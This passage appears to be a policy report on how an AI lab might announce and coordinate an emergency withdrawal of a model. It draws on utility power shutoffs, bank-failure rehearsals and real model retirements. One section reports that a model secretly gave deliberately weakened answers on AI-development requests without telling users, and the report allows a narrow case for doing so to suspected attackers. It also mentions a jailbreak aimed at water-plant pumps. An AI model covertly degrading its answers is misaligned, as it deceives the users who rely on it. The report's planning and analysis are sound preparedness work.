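- The website. PG&E's warnings sent customers to its website, which was down or unusable for most of the first shutoff. The company had run simulations and split its servers between two data centres, but it had not tested the servers that held the site's fixed content.
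- The maps. Online maps exaggerated the affected area by up to 20%, so local officials spent time preparing buildings that were never going to lose power.
- The data for local governments. San José logged in to its private portal and found information about Bakersfield, about 200 miles away.
- Direct warnings. About 50,000 customers got no advance notice. They included about 1,100 members of the Medical Baseline programme, who may need electricity to run medical devices or refrigerate medicines.

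PG&E's call centres did well, answering within ten seconds on average although calls rose to as much as five times the normal number. The company had forecast how many staff it would need and trained extra agents.

PG&E knew in September that it lacked contact details for up to 5% of its customers. It also hadn't tested its method for identifying which customers would lose power. San José had employees ready to knock on the doors of medical customers whom PG&E couldn't reach. But PG&E insisted on sending the names through the county, and the city received them only 30 minutes before the shutoff.

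In its defence, PG&E pointed out that it had warned about 97% of the people affected. It argued that regulators should not punish a utility for falling short of perfection, and that nobody had proved that a missed notice harmed anyone. The regulator disagreed and set the penalty at $106 million, less $86 million that PG&E had already credited to customers.

Missed notices made up almost 99% of the total, partly because the regulator counted each unwarned customer as a separate violation but each day of website failure as only one. For the first shutoff, it charged PG&E $600 for each customer the company failed to warn, and a further $2,000 for each of those in the medical programme. It charged five times as much for the later shutoffs because PG&E by then knew about the problem.

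A 97% success rate would not be good enough for a lab's priority list either. If Larkfield had 200 customers on its list, it would fail to warn six, any of which could be a hospital.

### The notices that California requires

CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) sets out when a utility should tell people about a shutoff, if conditions allow:

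| When | Whom the utility tells |
|---|---|
| 48 to 72 hours before | Emergency services, water and telephone companies, and other priority contacts |
| 24 to 48 hours before | Everyone else who may lose power |
| 1 to 4 hours before | Everyone affected |
| When the power goes off | Everyone affected |
| Just before the power returns | Everyone affected |
| When all power is back | Everyone affected |
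| Within two hours of cancelling a shutoff | Everyone affected, including priority contacts |

Utilities must keep a 24-hour contact and at least one backup for each emergency service, and update the lists every year, at least two months before the fire season. They have to respond to a request for a delay only if it comes from an emergency service or similar organisation, and the utilities still make the final decision. Larkfield could adopt the same rule, so that an ambulance service could ask for another hour but a big retailer couldn't.

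The rules also require every utility to rehearse a shutoff by 1 July each year, with the same decision-makers and communication channels it would use in a real one. The rehearsals include both tabletop and functional exercises, and should consider the worst case without interrupting anyone's power. Utilities must then report what they learned.

It is hard to tell whether PG&E has improved. The company said that repairs to its website after the first shutoff let it cope with the larger ones later that month. But the regulator's staff found that in 2020 PG&E had failed to notify customers when it cut their power. According to the draft of CPUC's *Resolution M-4877* (2025), PG&E missed about 146,000 notifications in 2021 and about 4,300 in 2022 and 2023 combined. However, it carried out only two shutoffs in those two years, so it had far fewer notices to send.

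The number then rose again, and for 2024 PG&E reported 10,559 notification failures in five shutoffs that together affected about 50,000 customers. Each customer should receive several notices and may miss more than one, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of them heard nothing.

PG&E's record is also harder to interpret because of how the company counts failures. Its *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026) says a notice does not count as a failure if the weather changed too fast for staff to send it on time. PG&E missed the 48-to-72-hour notices for this reason in July 2026, although its staff had already begun making informal calls to emergency services (PG&E, 2026). None of these figures shows that the yearly exercises have made warnings more reliable.

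A lab can't copy California's lead times. A utility usually has a day or more of warning before fire weather, while Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after receiving the government's letter. Announcing a withdrawal a day ahead would also tell attackers how long they have left. A lab could more easily copy the order of the notices and the rule that customers should be notified again when the service is about to return.

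### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

PG&E's customers could use any electricity, but some chatbot users want one particular model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default for 451 days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with the old model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users.

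Some users reacted intensely. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked to have the earlier model back. Others had practical objections. One found that GPT-5 reasoned poorly and sometimes contradicted itself.

OpenAI seems to have expected users to welcome an upgrade. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch event. Three months later, an OpenAI employee wrote on social media that GPT-4o was badly aligned and that they hoped it "dies soon". The employee deleted the post, but others had already copied it.

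OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but many of those users were determined to keep it. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. People wrote about their attachment to the model, but also doubted that the replacement was adequate and objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. We can't tell from the posts how common these views were, since they come only from people who used the campaign's hashtag, some of whom probably posted many times.

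Users' attachment to a model could make some halts harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If a lab withdrew a model because it fostered unhealthy dependence, the users most at risk might object most strongly, and losing the model suddenly might also harm them.

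Users might be more patient with a lab that had discovered a danger than they were with OpenAI, which was replacing an old product. But the quiet acceptance of Fable 5's halt after three days would be a poor guide to how people would react to losing a model they had used daily for a year. Larkfield should be ready to tell users what will happen to their saved conversations, whether Lark may return, and where they can find support if the loss distresses them. It should also ask its staff not to joke about the model in public.

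### The wording of Anthropic's notice of 12 June

The notice that Anthropic published on 12 June 2026 opens well, with the essentials for customers in its first three sentences: the government has ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, Anthropic must therefore disable both models for every customer, and its other models still work.

In most of what follows, Anthropic argues against the order. It uses eight bullet points to defend its safeguards, partly by citing the thousands of hours that its staff, two governments and outside companies had spent testing them. It then disputes the government's evidence and the case for withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak. It agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but says this order lacked a fair and transparent process. It apologizes to customers in the second-to-last sentence.

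The notice does not include the hour at which access will end, a recommended replacement, what will happen to an agent in the middle of a task, or any information about refunds, all of which a customer might need that evening. Anthropic promises more details within 24 hours, but it does so in a passage about the evidence, and it gives no time for the next update on access. The company may have sent practical instructions by email or put them in its developer documentation.

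Anthropic had good reasons to argue its case, since the government had just called its product a security risk and customers deciding whether to keep using Claude would want to know whether that was true. But putting the argument and the instructions in one document made both less effective. Engineers looking for instructions had to read through a dispute about jailbreaks, and the officials who could lift the order saw their decision called "a misunderstanding" in a service notice.

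By making the argument, Anthropic also committed itself to an account of the evidence within hours of receiving the order, and it later had to add the exploit code to that account. The notice described the technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Publishing this was harmless if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but otherwise it told people what to try on other models.

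A lab could avoid much of this by publishing two linked documents, a service notice that staff update as the facts change and a dated statement of the company's position. The service notice can be short. In its message of 30 June, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic took two sentences to say that the government had lifted the controls, access would start returning the next day, and more news would follow.

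### Undisclosed limits on Fable 5

Anthropic had damaged its credibility with some users days before the withdrawal. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model launched with a hidden restriction. When it detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly passed the request to a less powerful model.

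Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit only in one paragraph of a 319-page technical document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the launch on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

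A lab in the middle of a halt may be tempted to do something similar by quietly weakening Lark's answers about industrial equipment, to avoid a public announcement and keep attackers guessing. There is a reasonable case for doing this for a few hours to accounts the lab already suspects, because an attacker can learn from a visible refusal which requests to disguise. The case is much weaker for ordinary customers, because an engineer who does not know that Larkfield deliberately worsened an answer about a pump may act on it. If Finch answers a request meant for Lark, the user should see Finch's name.

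### Does it help to break bad news first?

Psychologists have tested whether people judge someone less harshly for "stealing thunder", which means revealing the bad news before anyone else does. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) introduced the idea and found that mock jurors were more favourable to a side whose own lawyer revealed the damaging evidence first. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2014) found a similar benefit for companies, but mainly for those that already had a poor reputation.

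The benefit is also fragile. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that it shrank when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure was a tactic. A journalist could easily do the same to a lab by reporting that it announced a problem only because a newspaper was about to publish the story.

In more recent experiments, people found doctors and politicians more trustworthy if they explained why they were admitting a mistake or how they had discovered it, even without revealing more about the mistake. These explanations did not make them seem more competent. Larkfield could therefore gain some trust, even while the facts are incomplete, by saying that an outside researcher reported the problem and that its own testers then reproduced it, as long as the researcher agrees.

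In most of these studies, people give ratings soon after reading about an invented case, so even a large effect wouldn't show how many customers a lab would keep. The cases also usually describe a fault that did occur, whereas a lab announcing a halt may be admitting to a danger that turns out not to exist. If the danger is real, the announcement may help people exploit it. The research supports telling people early but gives little guidance on how much to tell them.

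### Who should hear first

If Larkfield decides at 11:45 am to withdraw Lark at noon, it could use this order. The times are rough judgements.

| Time | Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 am | Staff who will carry out the halt or answer customers | Instructions, the public notice, and a reminder not to discuss it outside the company |
| 11:50 am | Customers on the priority list | An automatic text and email that ask for confirmation, then a phone call |
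| 11:55 am | Government contacts | A call about what attackers might target and how sure Larkfield is |
| Noon | All users and the remaining staff | The notice, in the app, on a status page and in the API's error message |
| 12:05 pm | The press | The same notice and the name of a spokesperson |

Larkfield should tell staff first because customers will start calling them immediately. But it shouldn't brief the whole company at 11:45 am, since a message to thousands of employees is likely to reach reporters before noon.

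Ten people making five-minute calls would need 100 minutes to phone all 200 priority customers. If 140 customers confirm that they received the automatic message, the callers can reach the other 60 in half an hour. Some will still not hear until after Lark is halted, so the callers should start with the emergency services.

The people in most danger may not be customers. In Larkfield's scenario, the jailbreak produces instructions for disabling pumps at water-treatment plants, and the company may have no contacts at any of them. A government cybersecurity agency could warn the plants quickly, which is a reason to call it before noon even if the law allows more time for a formal report.

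This order works only if Larkfield can spare 15 minutes. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the engineers should turn Lark off immediately and everyone else should hear afterwards. If the news leaks, the company should publish its notice immediately while making the calls.

### A sample holding statement

A holding statement is a short public notice that a lab prepares in advance and issues before it has all the facts. Larkfield could fill in the details of this one in a few minutes:

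> We switched off Lark for all customers at 12:00 pm Eastern time today. This morning we received a report that people can get around some of its safeguards. We have reproduced part of the problem but don't yet know how serious it is. We are not describing the technique for now, because that could help people misuse it. Requests to Lark now return an error. We are moving servers to our older model, Finch, but many requests to Finch will fail until about 2:30 pm. Please check Finch's work carefully, because it makes more mistakes than Lark. If a Lark agent was working for you, please check any files it was changing. If losing Lark puts anyone's health or safety at risk, call [number] at any hour. We have kept your saved conversations. We have not decided when Lark will return, but we will post an update here at 3:00 pm, even if we have nothing new.

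Larkfield needs other versions of the statement too. If a government has ordered the halt, the first paragraph should say so and link to the company's position. If Lark is still running while the company investigates, the statement should say that and explain any restrictions. In the scenario, the reporter's article appears at 11:15 am, half an hour before the players have to decide, so they will need the version for an ongoing investigation first.

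The statement leaves out the common phrase "we have no evidence of misuse" because a company could truthfully say this without having looked for any. Larkfield can add the phrase once somebody has searched the logs, and should say which period the search covered.

### What to say about the danger

A vague statement protects the public only while attackers don't know the details. Before the article appears, Larkfield has good reason not to mention water plants or publish any of the prompt. Once the article is out, attackers can see half the prompt in a screenshot, so silence mostly keeps information from plant operators. Larkfield should then confirm which kind of equipment is involved and tell operators how to protect it, but still withhold the rest of the prompt.

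For each detail, staff can ask who could do something useful with it and whether those people could hear it privately. Customers need to know that an agent may have left files half-changed, but not how the jailbreak works. Another lab whose model might have the same weakness does need to know how it works, but can receive the prompt in confidence. Larkfield should also say that it is withholding something and promise to publish more once the weakness is fixed, because otherwise people may reasonably suspect that it is hiding its own mistakes.

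Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than executives might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it somewhat more. But the experiments covered topics such as unemployment figures, and readers might react differently to a possible attack on their water supply.

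Larkfield's safety officer may think there is only a 5% chance that a halt would prevent serious harm. Publishing that number on the first day would probably mislead people, because it is one person's rough guess and others in the company disagree. Larkfield would do better to say that the danger is unconfirmed and the halt is a precaution, then list the tests under way and when they should finish.

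If a lab follows a rule under which most halts will prove unnecessary, it should tell the public so before any halt happens. California's utilities must distinguish a possible power shutoff, based on a forecast for the week ahead, from a more likely one a day or two away. A lab could similarly label each halt "precautionary" or "confirmed" and change the label as evidence arrives. When a halt turns out to be a false alarm, the lab should announce that as prominently as it announced the halt.

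### Practising the announcement

Larkfield can test the equipment on an ordinary day. Engineers can send the status page many times its normal traffic and check that it stays up when the company's main systems are down. One night a year, staff can send a clearly marked test message to the priority list and count how many people confirm it within 15 minutes. This would reveal dead phone numbers like those PG&E had. Few customers should object if the company had told them to expect a test at some point.

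To test the wording, the organiser gives the notice to ten employees who took no part in the drill, takes it away after a minute, and asks whether Lark is working, what they should do now and when they will hear more. If several get an answer wrong, the writers should change the notice, even if lawyers have checked it carefully.

A controller then plays a reporter at a press conference. The questions should be hostile but fair:

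- What did you know last night?
- Would you have switched Lark off if we hadn't called you?
- Can you promise that Finch doesn't have the same flaw?
- Did you warn the water companies before you warned your paying customers?
- Has anyone been hurt, and how would you know?

The first question is risky to answer because the holding statement says Larkfield received the report "this morning", but in the leaked message an engineer says the company should have pulled Lark the night before. Somebody may have known about the problem before the researcher's email arrived. If a spokesperson repeats "this morning" without asking the engineer, Larkfield could face an accusation of lying as well as a technical problem. The right answer at that point is that Larkfield is checking when its staff first learned of the problem and will report back at a stated time.

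A second leak can test what the company tells its staff. Ten minutes after managers send a message to all employees, the organiser posts it on a simulated news site. The players look for anything that contradicts the public notice, such as a reassurance to staff that Lark will return tomorrow. The organiser can also have a fictional employee mock users who say they miss Lark, then see who responds and whether the company apologises.

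The false rumour should be plausible and slow to disprove. At 2:00 pm an anonymous account claims that hackers have stolen Lark's weights and that the jailbreak is a cover story. The press team will want to deny it at once, but only the security team can check, and that may take hours. Until then, the spokesperson can honestly say only that Larkfield has seen no sign of a theft so far, is checking, and expects to know more by a given time. The organiser should see whether anyone asks the security team before the press team issues a denial.

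In a harder version, customers receive a fake notice that offers early access to Lark if they log in through a link. The players have to warn customers without making them distrust the genuine notices. This is much easier if Larkfield told customers beforehand that it posts every notice on one status page and never asks for a password during a halt.

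## Practising with governments, cloud companies and rival labs

During a halt, Larkfield controls what its own staff do and say, but it depends on other organisations for much of the rest. A cloud company may have to remove Lark from its service. A government agency may hold the only evidence that somebody is using the jailbreak, and a rival's model may have the same weakness. If Larkfield and these organisations have never practised together, they will have to work out, while the danger continues, whom to call and what they may legally share.

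Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that labs' safety policies set triggers for action inside one company but hardly cover how labs, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together. Mengesha blames incentives, since each lab would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

Financial authorities have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A large bank operates in many countries, so its failure over a single weekend can involve a dozen authorities. They rehearse such failures regularly, but when they faced two real ones in March 2023, they departed from their plans in both cases.

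### How authorities rehearse a bank's failure

Regulators call the management of a bank's failure "resolution". They may put the bank into insolvency, sell it, or "bail in" its creditors. In a bail-in, they cancel the existing shares and turn some of the bank's debt into new shares so that the bank can reopen with enough capital.

The most senior rehearsals bring together officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Banking Union. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, hosted one on Saturday 18 April 2026. FDIC (2026) listed 11 participating bodies, including central banks, finance ministries and market regulators, many of them represented by their heads. The series goes back to at least 2014, according to *US, European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning* from the SRB,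 the EU body that handles failing banks. The 2026 exercise coincided with the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, when many of these officials are already in Washington. Labs could similarly schedule a rehearsal to coincide with an AI summit.

Little public information exists about these exercises beyond officials' general descriptions. The FDIC and SRB (2026) both described the aim as understanding each other's rules and coordinating better, but published no scenario or results. Dave Ramsden, the Bank of England's deputy governor responsible for resolution, said in early 2026 that the exercises test how authorities would respond in practice and build a common understanding of how to resolve a global bank.

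The Bank of England's sector-wide simulations include the companies as well. The Bank's *SIMEX 22* (2022) describes a two-day exercise with 50 regulated firms. Its *SIMEX 24* (2024) reports a simulation of an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector would have to shut down and restart. A partnership of authorities and industry designs these exercises and oversees the plan they test. This makes the plan easier to correct, but it also gives the partnership some reason to judge its own work leniently.

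In April 2026 the Bank of England launched a year-long stress test on the failure of a cloud provider. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, companies that it doesn't regulate can join such tests as observers and advisers. An AI lab could ask to take part on those terms, which would be much easier than organising its own exercise for banks. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that the Bank is also considering AI scenarios in which many firms are disrupted at once and have less time to respond.

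Even experienced organisations can struggle with basic communication. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world simulated the failure of the same imaginary member. Clearing houses guarantee trades, and when a member fails they auction its positions to other members. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international* (2026) says their procedures and ways of communicating differed, which made the auctions harder for members and could have hidden costs. The Bank of England's report on the exercise proposed a standard auction file and less reliance on email. A cloud company that sells models from five labs would have a similar problem if each lab sent its withdrawal orders in a different format.

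Large British banks must also show that they could carry out their failure plans. The Bank of England assesses eight banks and publishes the weaknesses it finds at each. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Confident in UK Banks Crisis Plans* reported that several of Barclays' contracts lacked suitable wording for a resolution, and that Lloyds might not be able to value its business in enough detail. The next assessment begins in 2026, and its tests will follow the timelines of a real resolution. Ramsden said the Bank had made the assessments less frequent but more realistic. No regulator appears to publish similar findings about AI labs' plans for a halt.

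### Silicon Valley Bank UK

On Friday 10 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank UK withdrew £2.9 billion, 30% of its deposits. That afternoon, US authorities told the Bank of England that they were taking over the UK bank's Californian parent. Ramsden described what followed in a speech that December.

The Bank of England's plan for a British bank of this size was to put it into insolvency. Most customers would have received up to £85,000 from the deposit insurance scheme, but businesses with more than that could have lost access to the rest. On Friday evening, the Bank announced that it intended to follow the plan unless it received meaningful new information. Potential buyers also learned from the announcement that the bank was for sale.

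By Saturday evening a sale looked possible, but the Bank continued to prepare for insolvency because it could not be sure of finding a buyer or completing a sale in time. The authorities chose a bid from HSBC before markets opened on Monday and announced the sale at 7 am. Customers kept access to all their deposits, and taxpayers lost nothing.

The authorities succeeded partly by abandoning their plan. They had the legal power to sell the bank quickly, and enough staff to prepare a sale and an insolvency at the same time. They were also lucky to find a willing buyer. Practice alone can't explain the result, since British authorities had also rehearsed bank failures before the 2007 crisis and were still unprepared for it. Ramsden's account is also not independent, because he was one of the people in charge.

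The weekend also exposed a flaw in the plan. The Bank had treated insolvency as suitable for smaller banks, but concluded afterwards that a small bank's failure can spread panic if other banks seem to have the same problem. A 2025 law lets the Bank use industry money to recapitalise a small bank and keep it open.

Larkfield could copy the parallel preparation by having some engineers prepare to withdraw Lark while others test whether blocking one kind of request would be enough. If the narrower measure fails, testing it will not have delayed the withdrawal. Larkfield should set a deadline for choosing between blocking and withdrawal, because it won't have a market opening on Monday to force the decision.

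### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was far larger, and the Swiss authorities had months to prepare for its failure. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, describes the preparations. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, began intensive meetings with its foreign counterparts in the summer of 2022. It valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and cut the time it needed for a resolution to five days. Foreign authorities received near-final documents on Saturday 18 March 2023.

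Under the plan, Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost their entire investment, and more than 50 billion Swiss francs of the bank's debt would have become shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday under new management, with far more capital than it needed. Instead, on Sunday, the authorities backed a takeover by its rival UBS. The government issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote, and it guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, a guarantee UBS gave up in August.

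The Swiss authorities doubted that extra capital would bring back customers who had lost trust in Credit Suisse. They also feared that imposing losses on bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quotes the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, as saying that winding up such a bank was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable".

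The FSB concluded that the plan was workable and had given the Swiss a real alternative. Foreign authorities confirmed that they had been ready to support it. But the FSB's members had designed the rules behind the plan, so they had reason to defend them. The Swiss Expert Group on Banking Stability thought the takeover raised questions about whether those rules were viable. Most people the group interviewed considered a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss authorities did. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because the authorities never tried the plan.

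A lab could end up in the same position, with a withdrawal procedure that works in every test and executives who won't use it because they fear what would happen to hospitals the next morning. The Swiss had not planned to sell the bank as part of a resolution, because they thought it too large and complex. The FSB recommended preparing several options and learning more about the likely effects of a bail-in. A lab's drill should therefore continue past the moment of withdrawal, so that executives see how customers cope before they have to make the real decision.

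### Government exercises on AI

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, though mostly from the government's perspective. RAND Europe ran three tabletop exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had public backing and state funding.

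The officials had trouble deciding when frequent AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A severity scale for jailbreaks would only partly help, because it measures what a technique makes possible, and ministers also need to know how much damage the country is suffering. A government could decide in advance, for example, that ministers will meet if attacks disrupt three hospitals on the same day.

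The state's support for FlowGPT's developer made action harder. If ministers restricted the model, they would be admitting a failure of oversight and harming a company they had called a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account of the risks. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, the government distrusted the developer instead. Governments may ignore strong evidence against a company they support and act on weak evidence against one they distrust. An organiser could test for both by giving officials the same file twice, once about a company their government funds and once about a company it is fighting in court.

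In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The officials could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one developer, and their proposals included protecting vulnerable systems. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a broad public warning.

Shamir and colleagues recorded what 45 to 60 officials said in a discussion, which is weak evidence of what their governments would do. But the officials depended on the developer, and Smith and colleagues found something similar in RAND's American exercises, where some players also wanted help from AI labs.

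CISA's two exercises in the United States brought companies and government together. The second included AI developers and critical infrastructure companies that were adopting AI. The infrastructure companies could explain how a halt would affect a power plant or a hospital, while a lab's staff could only guess. An organiser could adapt the format to a halt by telling the infrastructure companies that the model they use will go offline in an hour. CISA lists exercise scenarios among its resources, so the organiser may not need to write one from scratch.

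### Reporting duties and government channels

A lab that halts a model may also have to report an incident to several governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares some of the reporting rules, and this table adds California's general deadline.

| Rule | What the lab must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
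| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage lawyers to report sooner.

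Most of these deadlines are too slow to help anyone decide on a halt. Anthropic, for example, took Fable 5 offline about nine hours after the government's first demand. A jailbreak that nobody has misused may not even count as a reportable incident. The deadlines can still make a halt harder, because staff must write formal reports while the facts are changing. In a drill, one lawyer could draft the California report on the first day and another could draft the New York report on the third. The organiser can then check whether the reports contradict each other, and whether the lab corrected the California report when it learned more.

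The faster channels in the United States are mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security provided for a clearinghouse through which agencies can deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach behind the order. But the order came only ten days before the withdrawal of Fable 5, so the two sides had little time to practise using any new channel.

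After the dispute, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse. It also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. If someone finds a significant jailbreak, Anthropic will "quickly" investigate and notify the appropriate officials, then give them any new safeguards to test. It will also provide staff and computing power for the government's tests.

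These promises would have helped in June, when the Treasury secretary heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. But they set no deadline beyond "quickly", and they mostly cover what Anthropic will tell the government. In June, Anthropic also lacked information from the government, including the National Security Agency's conclusions. A drill should test whether officials can pass on that kind of finding within an hour.

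Governments may also ask a lab to limit a model without ordering it to. In 2026 officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is easier to follow before a wide launch, because few customers depend on the model. But the lab and officials still have to agree on who counts as vetted, who checks the partners' employees, and what would end the restriction. In June, two weeks passed before the Commerce Department approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5. A lab could save some of that time by keeping a proposed list ready and asking officials to criticise it during a drill.

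### Should rival labs halt together?

If several labs' models have the same dangerous ability, halting one of them may achieve little. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that labs respond together. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause work on it and tell the other labs. All of them would then stop developing and launching similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research. They would resume only after investigating the danger and meeting a safety threshold. The scheme could take four forms:

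- Voluntary pausing. Labs publish their test results, and public pressure persuades them to pause.
- A contract. Labs agree to pause together and pay a penalty if they break the agreement.
- A shared auditor. One outside organisation tests every lab's models, tells the labs when to pause and decides when they may resume.
- A legal requirement. A regulator enforces the pause and approves the restart.

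Alaga and Schuett considered the shared auditor especially promising because it seemed useful and achievable, but they thought governments should eventually require pauses by law. They acknowledged having no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They also left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and which other models count as "similar". Labs would have strong reasons to argue about both questions. A trailing lab might want a pause to catch up, while the leader might want one to hold its rivals back.

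Competition law is a serious obstacle. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that jointly stop selling their best products could break both laws. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers claimed that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

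Alaga and Schuett reply that each lab could commit to pausing without consulting the others. Labs could also warn each other about a danger without mentioning their own plans, or leave the communication to an auditor or regulator. These precautions would reduce the legal risk, but an agreement made through a middleman can still be illegal. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had colluded through a retailer. A government order or a specific legal exemption would be safer.

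For rival labs, sharing a technical warning carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Information about a jailbreak that helps people attack computers seems close to what they had in mind, though a lab should check with its lawyers before an emergency.

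Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of imagined emergencies. Each plan would specify the trigger for action, the steps the organisation would take and the resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two labs relying on the same spare servers. The authority could keep the plans from the public, but the organisations concerned, including rival labs, could see each other's. Labs may resist, partly because a written trigger limits their freedom to decide later.

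Nobody seems to have measured how often a lone halt merely moves users elsewhere. Its effect on the danger depends mainly on where attackers go. If Larkfield withdraws Lark, 60% of attackers move to a rival's model, and the jailbreak works half as well there, the halt would prevent 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the harm. With the earlier figures of $60 million for a three-day halt and $5 billion for the possible harm, Larkfield should then halt Lark if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1.7%, compared with 1.2% when the halt prevented all the harm.

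If every attacker moved to the rival's model and the jailbreak worked 90% as well there, the halt would prevent only 10% of the harm, and the threshold would rise to 12%. If the rival fixed its model after a warning from Larkfield, the threshold would fall back to 1.2%. Warning the rival could therefore prevent more harm than staying offline for an extra day. Ordinary customers who switch reduce Larkfield's revenue, but they add to the danger only if the rival's model is less safe.

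### What a joint drill should test

Larkfield could start with a half-day exercise with one cloud company, one rival lab and officials from two governments. The officials should be people who would handle a real emergency, and an antitrust lawyer should be present whenever the two labs talk.

The organiser first tests the contact lists by calling everyone early on a Saturday morning. The organiser records how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision, since a duty officer may answer at once and then spend two hours looking for a superior. The list should cover several time zones. After the Credit Suisse takeover, the FSB advised authorities to contact, well in advance, the countries where markets open first. It also noted that the US Securities and Exchange Commission took some time to join the planning group because its commissioners had to approve the terms. Larkfield should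 sign its confidentiality agreements before it needs them.

A controller can then phone the cloud company, pretend to be Larkfield's safety officer and order it to remove Lark. The cloud company should call back on a number it already has. If it obeys the caller instead, anyone who can imitate the safety officer could take Lark away from thousands of customers. Once the real order arrives, the cloud company can remove an old, little-used model and record how long that takes.

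To test evidence sharing, the organiser splits the evidence so that no player alone has enough to justify a halt. Larkfield knows that the jailbreak works in three of 20 attempts. The rival lab knows that one account has asked its model about pumps at 12 water plants. A government agency has a secret report that pumps at one of those plants stopped without explanation. The organiser watches whether the players put these facts together within two hours, and what they reveal in the process.

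The rival needs Larkfield's prompt to test its own model, but it doesn't need Larkfield's customer list or launch dates. The lawyer should interrupt if anyone asks whether the other lab will pause too. The official may be unable to share the secret report but could still ask the rival which plants appeared in its records. If only one Larkfield employee is cleared to read the report, the players must decide how that person can advise a chief executive who isn't.

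Players also need a shared way to describe how serious a problem is. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks has five levels, while China's guidelines for generative AI emergencies have four levels and ten categories of incident, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A "level 3" warning could easily confuse someone who uses a different scale. The organiser can ask each player to write down what they think the warning means, then compare the answers.

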